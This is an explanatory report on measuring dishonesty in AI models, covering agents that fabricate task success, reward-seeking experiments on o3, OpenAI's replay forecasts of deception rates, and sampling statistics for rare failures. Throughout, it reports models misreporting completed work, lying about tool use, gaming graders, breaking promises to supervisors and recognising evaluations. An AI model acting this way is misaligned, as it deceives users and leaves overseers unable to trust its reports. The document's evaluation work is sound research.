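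Wu and colleagues also tried giving models a reason to answer falsely, by having the user express a strong intuition that a connection exists. They report results for two models, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B. In both, the user's stated intuition pushed ρ towards invented connections but hardly changed δ. If δ measured lying, it should have risen when the models had a reason to lie.

Most models leaned in the same direction at every length. This is evidence against pure guessing, but a consistent flaw in reasoning could produce the same pattern. A correct follow-up answer shows that the model could find the gap in a shorter chain afterwards, but it may not have found the gap when it answered the long question. The test shows that models make systematic errors on harmless prompts. Showing deception would require evidence that the model had the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

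These puzzles are harmless but not typical requests. Agent benchmarks are also atypical, though less so. Nobody pushes those agents to lie, but benchmark designers favour hard tasks, which give agents more failures to cover up. A company whose agent fails 5% of its tasks should expect fabricated successes in far fewer runs than the 17% in Zhao and colleagues' data.

The company also can't multiply its 5% by their 26%, because the share of failures that agents misreport may change with task difficulty. In AppWorld, agents recorded success in 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. The company would have to measure both numbers on tasks like its own.

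### Training that rewards answers that look complete

The agents in these studies were not told to lie. One proposed explanation for their false reports is that training rewards answers that look complete. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the grader cannot tell finished work from work that only looks finished, training encourages both. Graders like those Advani tested would make the problem worse, because they would also penalise a model for admitting failure.

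Yang and colleagues warn of the same risk and point to Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its grades without making the predictions more accurate.

Testing whether a model has learned to please its grader is hard, because such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the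 reverse.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, on a programming task that it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief's effect grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Before it had seen any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing. We would expect this if ordinary training had already taught it that finishing earns reward.

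The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader wants. It is weaker evidence about fabrication in everyday work, because both honesty tests put the model under pressure and the o3 versions had none of the safety training that a released model gets. Højmark and colleagues also measured whether models adopted the coding style they thought the grader preferred. This tendency grew clearly over training on short Python problems and in the promise-breaking task, but the evidence was mixed on programming exercises that the model solved as an agent.

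One of Mehta's experiments also fits the explanation. Mehta gave agents a bug report after fixing the bug, so the right response was to change nothing. Each of the four models edited the correct code in 60–90% of runs. Training that seldom rewards an empty answer would produce this behaviour, but a model that trusts the user's bug report would also behave this way. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, grading one on its final report alone and the other by checking its report against the record. They could then compare how often each copy fabricates success.

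## Replaying real conversations through a new model

Logs of a model's real use exist only after its release, and the tasks built to test it beforehand don't match the mix of requests that users send. Deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues described in June 2026, is meant to test an unreleased model on a realistic mix. The developer takes recent conversations with the current model, removes the last reply from each and has the unreleased model write a new one. Graders then measure how often the new replies are dishonest, and the developer uses that rate to forecast the rate after release.

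### How a replay works

The method has five steps.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model reads the shortened conversation and writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
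4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and fix the grader's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the model's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked the old model to compare three laptops and then asked whether the cheapest was still in stock. The new model receives the whole exchange, including the old model's comparison, and has to answer the question about stock. If it says it checked the shop's website when it never opened the page, the grader flags the reply for lying about tools.

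Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so a long conversation is more likely to appear than a short one. This sampling method works for forecasting the share of replies that are dishonest, but it does not directly give the share of conversations that contain a dishonest reply, which is usually higher.

Fixing the graders in advance stops the researchers from adjusting a definition once they know the result. But a mistake in a grader then affects both the forecast and the later measurement. If a grader misses half the fabricated facts in each, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate. A successful forecast therefore shows that the replay resembles real use, but it doesn't show that the grader is accurate.

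The replay also covers only one reply. If the new model would have handled the earlier conversation differently, the user might never have sent the message it is answering. The user can't respond to the new reply, so a replay can't show a model repeating a false promise for hours, as ChatGPT did in the background-work case. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

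### The conversations and categories

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the versions that reason before they answer.

The researchers left out business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, conversations by OpenAI's own staff, and traffic from software that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about a customer-service assistant that runs on the same model under a company's own instructions.

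GPT-5 graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouragement of self-harm, and seven concern honesty. The other two are needless requests for confirmation and chain-of-thought remarks about being evaluated.

### Forecast and measured rates for GPT-5.4

The table gives rates for the seven honesty categories in cases per 100,000 replies. The forecasts come from GPT-5.4's replies to conversations that users originally had with GPT-5.2. The last column divides the larger of the forecast and measured GPT-5.4 rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast would give 1.0.

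| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
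| Claims background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 |

The replay method did best at predicting how often the new model would lie about tools. That rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, an increase nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's logs alone, and the replay forecast the new rate to within 5%.

Compared with GPT-5.2's measured rate, the forecast implied that fabricated facts, the most common kind of dishonesty, would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. The same comparison implied that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled. The measured rate for calculator hacking represents roughly 250 cases, so chance does not explain the gap between the forecast and the result.

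In five of the seven categories, GPT-5.2's measured rate was closer to the truth than the forecast was. Across all categories combined, the forecast was 975 cases per 100,000 replies and the measured rate was 1,113, an error of 12%. The combined error was this small because an overestimate of concealed uncertainty offset part of the underestimate of fabricated facts. A developer who publishes only a combined forecast of "deception" could therefore appear accurate while being wrong about most of the behaviours in it.

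OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error factor of 1.5 across all 20 categories and three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). According to the summary, the largest errors can be about ten times bigger.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and measured rates. This is weaker evidence of forecasting accuracy than it seems, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. In the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the forecasts correlate with the measured rates at about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

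### Scoring the forecasts against no change

A more demanding comparison is with the assumption that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. Williams and colleagues committed in advance to a score for this comparison. If *N* is the number of real replies graded, *K* the number that show the behaviour and *p* the forecast rate, then

score = −(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) ÷ *N*

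The score measures how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed the forecast, so lower is better. A forecaster gets the lowest average score by giving the true rate. For each of the 20 categories, the researchers took the difference between the scores for the replay and the no-change assumption, then averaged these differences.

A sign-flip test checked whether the average difference could be due to chance. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and calculates the share of combinations that favour the replay at least as much as the real result does. That share was 66% (*p* = 0.66), so the test gave no support to the claim that replaying beats assuming no change. The average slightly favoured assuming no change, although the replay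 scored better in 11 of the 20 categories.

Three honesty categories account for most of the difference between the replay's score and the no-change baseline. In units of one ten-thousandth, the replay gained 9.7 points over the baseline on lying about tools, but lost 10.0 on fabricated facts and 5.7 on calculator hacking. The other 17 categories together contributed a net loss of about 0.5. The score gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones, which is why an error of a factor of 2.5 on fabricated facts led to a larger loss than an error of a factor of 21 on calculator hacking. An evaluator who cares equally about proportional errors in every category would weigh these errors differently.

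The replay did better on behaviours whose rates changed a lot. It had the smaller error factor in eight of the 11 categories whose measured rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine steadier categories. Williams and colleagues attribute this pattern to a fixed bias in their system, which matters most when the true change is small.

This result is encouraging, but the comparison is biased against the "no change" forecast because it includes only categories in which that forecast was wrong by at least a factor of 1.5. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be, and a forecast of a large change may itself be wrong, as it was for fabricated facts.

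Still, developers have good reason to care most about large changes, because a model that behaves like its predecessor brings few surprises. Assuming no change can never predict a large increase, however well that assumption scores on average. Across the three releases, the replay predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes. It also predicted harmful content better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts did.

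### When the researchers fixed their predictions

Preregistration means recording predictions and the planned analysis before seeing the results, so nobody can choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Williams and colleagues filed predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April. By then they had collected the conversations they would use to check the new predictions, but nobody on the team looked at the measured rates until 21 April.

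The researchers therefore made the April forecasts without knowing the outcome, but the forecasts were not available when OpenAI decided to release the model. OpenAI's summary describes them only as preregistered. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the researchers could already have known how those models behaved.

After seeing the results, the researchers found that they had copied one figure wrongly. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. The mistake made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was. Correcting it changed the overall result:

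| Version | Categories in which the replay scored better | Method with the better average score | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of 6 March | 11 of 20 | No change | 0.64 |
| Predictions of 20 April | 12 of 20 | Replay | 0.20 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | No change | 0.66 |

None of the three versions gives good evidence that the replay is better overall. But Williams and colleagues published all of them, including a correction that weakened the case for their own method, so readers can see how much the conclusion depended on one number. Readers couldn't see this if a company published only its final forecast.

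OpenAI also used the early predictions in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the day before the March filing. The company used a pilot replay mainly to check for worrying deterioration, and concluded that the release was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misaligned behaviour. In the measured traffic, lying about tools was more than three times as common as with GPT-5.2, rising from 0.07% to 0.21% of replies. Whether that is "very significant" is a matter of judgement, but readers of the card might have expected a smaller increase.

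### Replay errors and changes in traffic

A forecast can miss for two reasons. The replay may not reproduce the conditions in which the released model works, or users may start sending different requests. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations: the old ones with GPT-5.2 and, after release, the new ones with GPT-5.4 itself. The overall error then splits into two parts:

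forecast ÷ measured rate = (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations ÷ measured rate)

The first bracket holds the model and the replay system fixed and changes only the conversations, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The second holds the model and the conversations fixed, so it measures the effect of the replay system. The two effects can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

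The replay system caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error factor in any category would have been about 2.5. The error factor for calculator hacking was 21, so changed traffic can explain a factor of 2.5 at most, and the replay system must have reduced the count at least eightfold.

This result is better news than the opposite, because a developer can improve its replay system but can't control what users will ask. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from the real product's. OpenAI has since corrected this, but the researchers have not yet shown that the correction removes the large errors.

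Changes in traffic may also matter more for some future releases than for these. GPT-5.4 did roughly the same job as GPT-5.2, so people had little reason to use it differently. If a new model could run a user's email account and earlier models couldn't, people would make requests that no old conversation contains.

Rates also drifted while a single model was in service. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, which may account for some of the drift. The researchers sampled old conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones would have been better. The drift is a reason to attach dates to any measured rate of dishonesty, since GPT-5.2's rate in December may differ from its rate in January.

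### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser for arithmetic while acting as if it were searching. This can lead the user to think the answer rests on a web source when the model consulted none. The case shows that a replay can discover a behavior but can badly misestimate how often it happens.

The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and accounted for most of the model's deception after release. A training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools, according to a passage from OpenAI's December 2025 account quoted by the forum user Jayjader.

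Someone writing honesty tests by hand would probably not have thought of this behaviour. GPT-5.1 had learned in training to do it in response to ordinary questions, so it also did it when old conversations with GPT-5 were replayed, even though GPT-5 had not behaved this way. Williams and colleagues found the behaviour when they ran their automated audit on GPT-5.1's replies in those conversations, so OpenAI could have found it before release.

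The researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran this test, and it was unusually common. They call the result limited evidence of how well the audit finds new problems. The audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour, so that release provided no further test of whether a replay would have found one in advance. The audit could also have missed something, particularly misbehaviour rarer than it was designed to detect.

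The replay for GPT-5.4 produced so little calculator hacking that OpenAI could reasonably have thought the problem was nearly solved. Finding a behaviour in a replay is good evidence that the model does it, but not finding it is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't, especially when the behaviour depends on a tool that the replay may not reproduce well.

### Forecasts for later models

In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that some rates of deception were higher than for GPT-5.4 and others were lower. In the replay, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI suspected that its privacy software, which removes names and other identifying details before a replay, might be causing false alarms. OpenAI does not explain how, but one possibility is that the model fills in a missing detail and the grader mistakes it for a fabrication.

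By July, OpenAI had changed how it presented the forecasts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares replays of the same traffic by the new and old models, instead of comparing a replay with a measured rate. If the replay system halves the rate for both models, the ratio between them stays correct. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty about 10% less often.

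One could turn such a ratio back into a forecast:

corrected forecast = old model's measured rate × (new model's replayed rate ÷ old model's replayed rate)

The correction works only if the replay distorts both models' behaviour equally, which may not be true when the two models use tools differently. Williams and colleagues published the figures needed to apply it to nine kinds of harmful content in GPT-5.4. Applying it moves the forecast closer to the measured rate in about half of the categories and further away in most of the others, so it is not a substitute for a better replay.

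Small changes in the GPT-5.6 results may be due to chance. OpenAI treated a change as significant if one that large would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing several categories. With nine categories, this rule could produce about one false finding on average even if nothing had changed.

The card does include a useful check on the replay itself, in which OpenAI had GPT-5.5 answer its own past conversations again and compared the results with its original replies. The median error factor was 1.5 for misaligned behaviour and 1.2 for harmful content, and several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. Any developer that publishes replay forecasts can run this check before releasing a new model, because it requires only the old one.

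OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in GPT-5.6 Sol's replies. The predicted rate of fabricated facts had increased, but the company was not very concerned because the rate was low and the grader for that category was known to be less precise. The grader's imprecision is a weak reason for reassurance because it does not show that the increase is false.

OpenAI did not check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against the rates measured after release, the last step of the method and the one that distinguishes a forecast from other pre-release test results. It had changed its replay system too much for a fair comparison. Improving the system was sensible, but OpenAI could have kept the old graders running alongside the new ones until it had finished the comparison.

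### Simulating the tools an agent uses

Chat replies are relatively easy to replay because most of what the model needs is in the conversation. Coding agents' work is harder to replay. An agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact other services, and the results depend on files and systems that have since changed. It is often impossible to reconstruct their earlier state exactly. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous because it could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

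Williams and colleagues therefore had another model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. It has several aids:

- the original record of the task, so that it can return the original result if the agent repeats a command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands safely
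- a searchable collection of past commands and responses from other tasks
- access to some network services that lets it read but not change anything

The original record also helps the simulator reproduce failures, such as a brief service outage. An agent has more reason to fabricate a result when a tool fails, so a simulator whose tools always worked would probably make agents look more honest than they are. But the record becomes less useful once the new model approaches the task differently, and the simulator then has to make up more of the results.

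To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The simulated version fooled the judge 11.6% of the time with none of the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The tasks came from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex.

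A score near 50% means this judge could not tell the versions apart, but they may still differ. The researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions against the judge over eight rounds, while also strengthening the judge. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated versions won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and, as OpenAI reported in September, 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons used different models and tasks, but they suggest a stronger judge can still find differences.

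An evaluator can better test a replay by checking whether it gives the right rate of misbehaviour. When GPT-5.4 redid tasks from its own traffic, the rate of each kind of misaligned behaviour was close to that in the real sessions, just about within the margins of error. The check used OpenAI's internal work, so the simulator may not do as well with a customer's code and tools.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Graders rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 4, where 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the behavior and would strongly object to it.

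| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks flagged at severity 3 or above | 0.135% (73 tasks) | 0.063% (34 tasks) |

These totals include problems other than dishonesty, such as using passwords without permission. OpenAI says most misaligned behaviour of this kind is mild, such as overstating confidence or exaggerating success. Astra was flagged less often for both deception and concealed uncertainty. Differences in the tasks cannot explain the drop, since the two models worked from the same starting points.

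Astra may have received fewer severe flags partly because it more often recognized that the replay could be an evaluation. Its chain of thought showed this awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the mix of models in the original traffic. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Suspicion expressed in the chain of thought therefore probably doesn't account for the improvement, but this comparison doesn't exclude tasks in which the model was suspicious without writing it down.

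The severe cases can include false reports about work. In one example from OpenAI's internal use, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When someone challenged it, it found that the program had inserted the expected answer. A replay can catch such a claim if the simulator keeps a complete record of what the agent ran, so that the grader can compare the draft with it.

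### A version that outsiders can run

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether an outsider could instead use WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates OpenAI had measured in real traffic.

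Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were correct about which of two OpenAI models behaved better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful to someone with no other information, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined the WildChat forecasts in more detail and added GPT-5 and o3. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider who measured 10 cases per 100,000 replies could therefore expect the real figure to be between about 1 and 110. An estimate that rough can do little more than distinguish a common behaviour from a very rare one.

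The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to tool use and longer tasks: misrepresented work completion, promises of background work, fabricated facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealed uncertainty. These are all the honesty categories in the GPT-5.4 table except claims of real-world experiences. The average of 2.44 therefore overstates how useful WildChat is for studying honesty, because that average includes many kinds of harmful content for which WildChat gives better forecasts.

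It is harder to say how much worse the six categories are. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest, but they give an average error factor of only 3.6 for all misaligned behaviour. The two figures must come from different calculations, and a few extreme errors may have inflated the larger one. A separate statistical comparison also found significantly larger errors in the six categories, so the problem is real.

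The age of the conversations probably explains much of it. People held them with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, before users commonly asked chatbots to carry out long tasks with tools, so the conversations give a model few chances to misreport the result of such a task. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

Replaying WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use. An outsider with access to GPT-5.1 and its browser could therefore have discovered the problem, even though the conversations were much older than the model. WildChat may be more useful for finding new kinds of dishonesty than for estimating how common the known ones are.

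Outsiders also usually lack access to the chain of thought, and forecasts made without it had somewhat larger errors on average. OpenAI could check the WildChat forecasts only for its own models. The people in WildChat were using ChatGPT, so their conversations may resemble OpenAI's traffic more than that of other companies. Someone who replays them through a model from Anthropic or Google can estimate its rate of dishonesty, but won't know how far the estimate is from the real rate until that company publishes a similar comparison.

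## Sampling when dishonesty is rare

At the rates measured for GPT-5.4, an evaluator who checks 1,000 replies should expect about three fabricated facts and will probably see no false claims of background work. The evaluator has to decide how many replies to check, and whether to draw them all at random or concentrate on the suspicious ones.

### How many replies a uniform sample needs

In a uniform sample, every reply has the same chance of selection. If *k* of *n* replies are dishonest, the estimated rate is *p* = *k*/*n*. The typical size of the error due to chance, known as the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For rare behaviour, it helps to divide this by the rate itself:

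relative standard error = √((1 − *p*) ÷ (*np*)) ≈ 1 ÷ √*k*

Precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of cases found. Ten cases give a relative standard error of about 32% and 100 cases give 10%, however many replies the evaluator read to find them. The table shows the corresponding sample sizes.

| True rate | Replies for a 95% chance of at least one case | Replies for a relative standard error of 30% | Replies for a relative standard error of 10% |
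|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 110,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.1 million | 10 million |

By this rule, measuring GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts to within 10% would take about 31,000 replies, and measuring its rate of false claims of background work as precisely would take 1.2 million. A company with an automated grader can check that many replies, but even the smaller number is too many for a team of people to read.

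Comparing two models takes more cases than measuring one. Suppose equal samples from an old and a new model contain 100 and 70 dishonest replies. The new model's rate is 30% lower, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rates runs from 0.52 to 0.95, so the improvement is probably real. With 10 and 7 dishonest replies, the ratio is the same, but the interval runs from 0.27 to 1.84, so the new model could easily be worse.

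These rules assume that the replies are independent, which fails if the evaluator draws whole conversations. A model that makes a false promise in one reply will often repeat it in the next. If each conversation has *m* replies and the correlation between replies in the same conversation is *r*, then *n* replies carry about as much information as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With ten replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, a sample of 10,000 replies is worth only about 2,700.

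### When the sample contains no cases

If the true rate of dishonest replies is *p*, the chance that *n* independent replies contain no dishonest ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit is known as the rule of three. An evaluator who finds no cases in 3,000 replies can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. One case in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two cases raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

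The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it. It also assumes that the grader misses nothing.

Sometimes an evaluator needs a single best guess instead of a limit, and zero is a bad one. The score that Williams and colleagues used to judge their forecasts includes the logarithm of the forecast rate, so a forecast of exactly zero would get an infinitely bad score as soon as one case turned up. They therefore used Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a case and half a clean reply to the counts:

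smoothed rate = (*K* + ½) ÷ (*N* + 1)

Here *K* is the number of cases among *N* replies. In Bayesian terms, the formula gives the expected rate after seeing the data, starting from a standard prior that favours neither high nor low rates. With 35 cases in 100,000 replies, smoothing barely changes the estimate. With none in 100,000, it gives 0.5 per 100,000, a sixth of the upper limit from the rule of three.

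When a sample contains no cases of dishonesty, the smoothed rate depends only on the sample's size. If neither of two models produces a case, but one was tested on 1,000 requests and the other on 100,000, the first gets a smoothed rate about 100 times higher. Anyone comparing smoothed rates should look at the raw counts too.

### OpenAI's detection threshold

Williams and colleagues also had to decide how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before they might miss it in their audit of GPT-5.4's traffic. They had about 700,000 replies and assumed they would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times. They also assumed there would be at most ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them.

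To keep the total risk at 5%, they allowed each of the ten kinds a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The threshold is the lowest rate that meets this condition. A behaviour that should occur 20 times on average has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the threshold is

20 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%

or one reply in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit almost seven times lower, but it applies to one known behaviour and a grader that needs only a single example.

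The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the audit detects every kind of dishonesty that occurs ten times in the sample, and nobody had measured whether it does. Calculator hacking, the audit's one known success, was much more common than that. A subtle kind of dishonesty could occur hundreds of times without the audit identifying it as new.

Even after a perfect audit, many failures could remain. In a service that sends a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur about 28,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues give the example of a rarer, catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing it.

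### Checking suspicious replies more often

For such rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as future work. The evaluator sorts replies into groups, checks a larger share of the replies in suspicious groups, and then weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

In a hypothetical log of a million turns, 2,500 are dishonest. A quick filter flags 20,000 turns, of which 2,000 are dishonest. The other 500 dishonest turns are among the 980,000 that the filter didn't flag. The evaluator doesn't know how many turns are dishonest in the full log or in either group, and can review at most 4,000 turns.

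Let *W*₁ and *W*₂ be the shares of the log in the flagged and unflagged groups (0.02 and 0.98), *p*₁ and *p*₂ the dishonest shares of each group, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of reviews. Then

estimated rate = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂

standard error = √(*W*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

| Use of the 4,000 reviews | Expected cases | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 10 | 32% |
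| 2,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged | 201 | 21% |
| 853 flagged and 3,147 unflagged | 87 | 18% |
| 4,000 flagged | 400 | No estimate of the overall rate |

Splitting the reviews equally between the flagged and unflagged groups finds 20 times as many cases as uniform sampling, but reduces the error by only about a third. Nearly all the additional cases come from the flagged group, where each one represents ten turns in the log. The evaluator expects about one case in the unflagged group, which would represent 490 turns. The estimate is 0.20% if the sample contains no unflagged cases, 0.25% if it contains one and 0.30% if it contains two.

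Reviewing more flagged turns would barely reduce the error. If the evaluator checked all 20,000 of them but still only 2,000 unflagged ones, the relative error would fall from 21% to 20%. A better filter would help much more. If it caught 2,400 of the 2,500 dishonest turns while flagging the same number of turns, the equal split would have a relative error of about 11%.

The third row shows the best allocation, which makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to *W*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). A flagged turn is about 196 times as likely as an unflagged one to be dishonest, but the evaluator should review flagged turns at only 13 times the rate. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) derives a similar rule for testing agents from different starting conditions, in which the tester favours each condition in proportion to the square root of its predicted chance of failure. In the example, the best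 allocation gives the same precision as a uniform sample of about 12,600 turns. An evaluator would need a small pilot study to approximate this allocation, because the formula uses the rates that the main study is meant to estimate.

With the equal split, there is a 36% chance that the unflagged sample contains no dishonest turns. The formula then sets the unflagged group's rate to exactly zero and produces a 95% interval of about 0.17% to 0.23%, which excludes the true rate of 0.25%. The evaluator can apply the rule of three to the unflagged group instead. Finding no cases in 2,000 reviews is consistent with a rate of up to 0.15% in that group, so the overall rate could be as high as about 0.35%.

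The best way to divide the reviews depends on their purpose. Reviewing only flagged turns is best for collecting examples to study or train against, and will find about 400, but it doesn't show how much the filter misses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction for searches for failing prompts, since finding one failure does not give its probability.

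OpenAI's LASER method (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) appears to belong with the filters. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and a logistic classifier is a simple formula that can turn such a list into a probability and needs little compute. OpenAI describes LASER as combining these classifiers with reasoning models to find "high-value data for evaluation". As described, it is a way to find cases for safety in general, not specifically for honesty.

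### Rare requests and rare answers

If one reply in 10,000 is dishonest, one request in 10,000 might make the model lie every time, or every request might make it lie once in 10,000 answers. A random sample of traffic cannot distinguish these two cases, because it contains only one answer to each request.

If a few requests always cause lies, a developer trying to fix the problem can identify what those requests have in common and train the model on similar ones. But if any request can cause a lie, the developer can't tell from the request whether the model will lie and has to check the answers.

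To separate the two, an evaluator can ask the model the same thing many times and record the share of dishonest answers. Researchers call the underlying probability the request's elicitation probability, *q*. The overall rate of dishonesty is the average of *q* over all requests. For *m* random requests with *r* answers to each, the variance (the square of the standard error) of the estimated overall rate is

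variance of *q* ÷ *m* + average of *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ (*mr*)

Extra answers to the same requests reduce only the second term. If one request in 10,000 always produces a lie, an evaluator who collects 100 answers to each of 100 requests has a 99% chance of seeing no lies. Collecting one answer to each of 10,000 different requests gives a better estimate of the overall rate.

Repeated answers help show how a model might respond to one important request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get past their refusals. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. With few answers per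 request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer of the requests than Qwen2.5 7B did, but by 1,000 answers per request it gave them to more.

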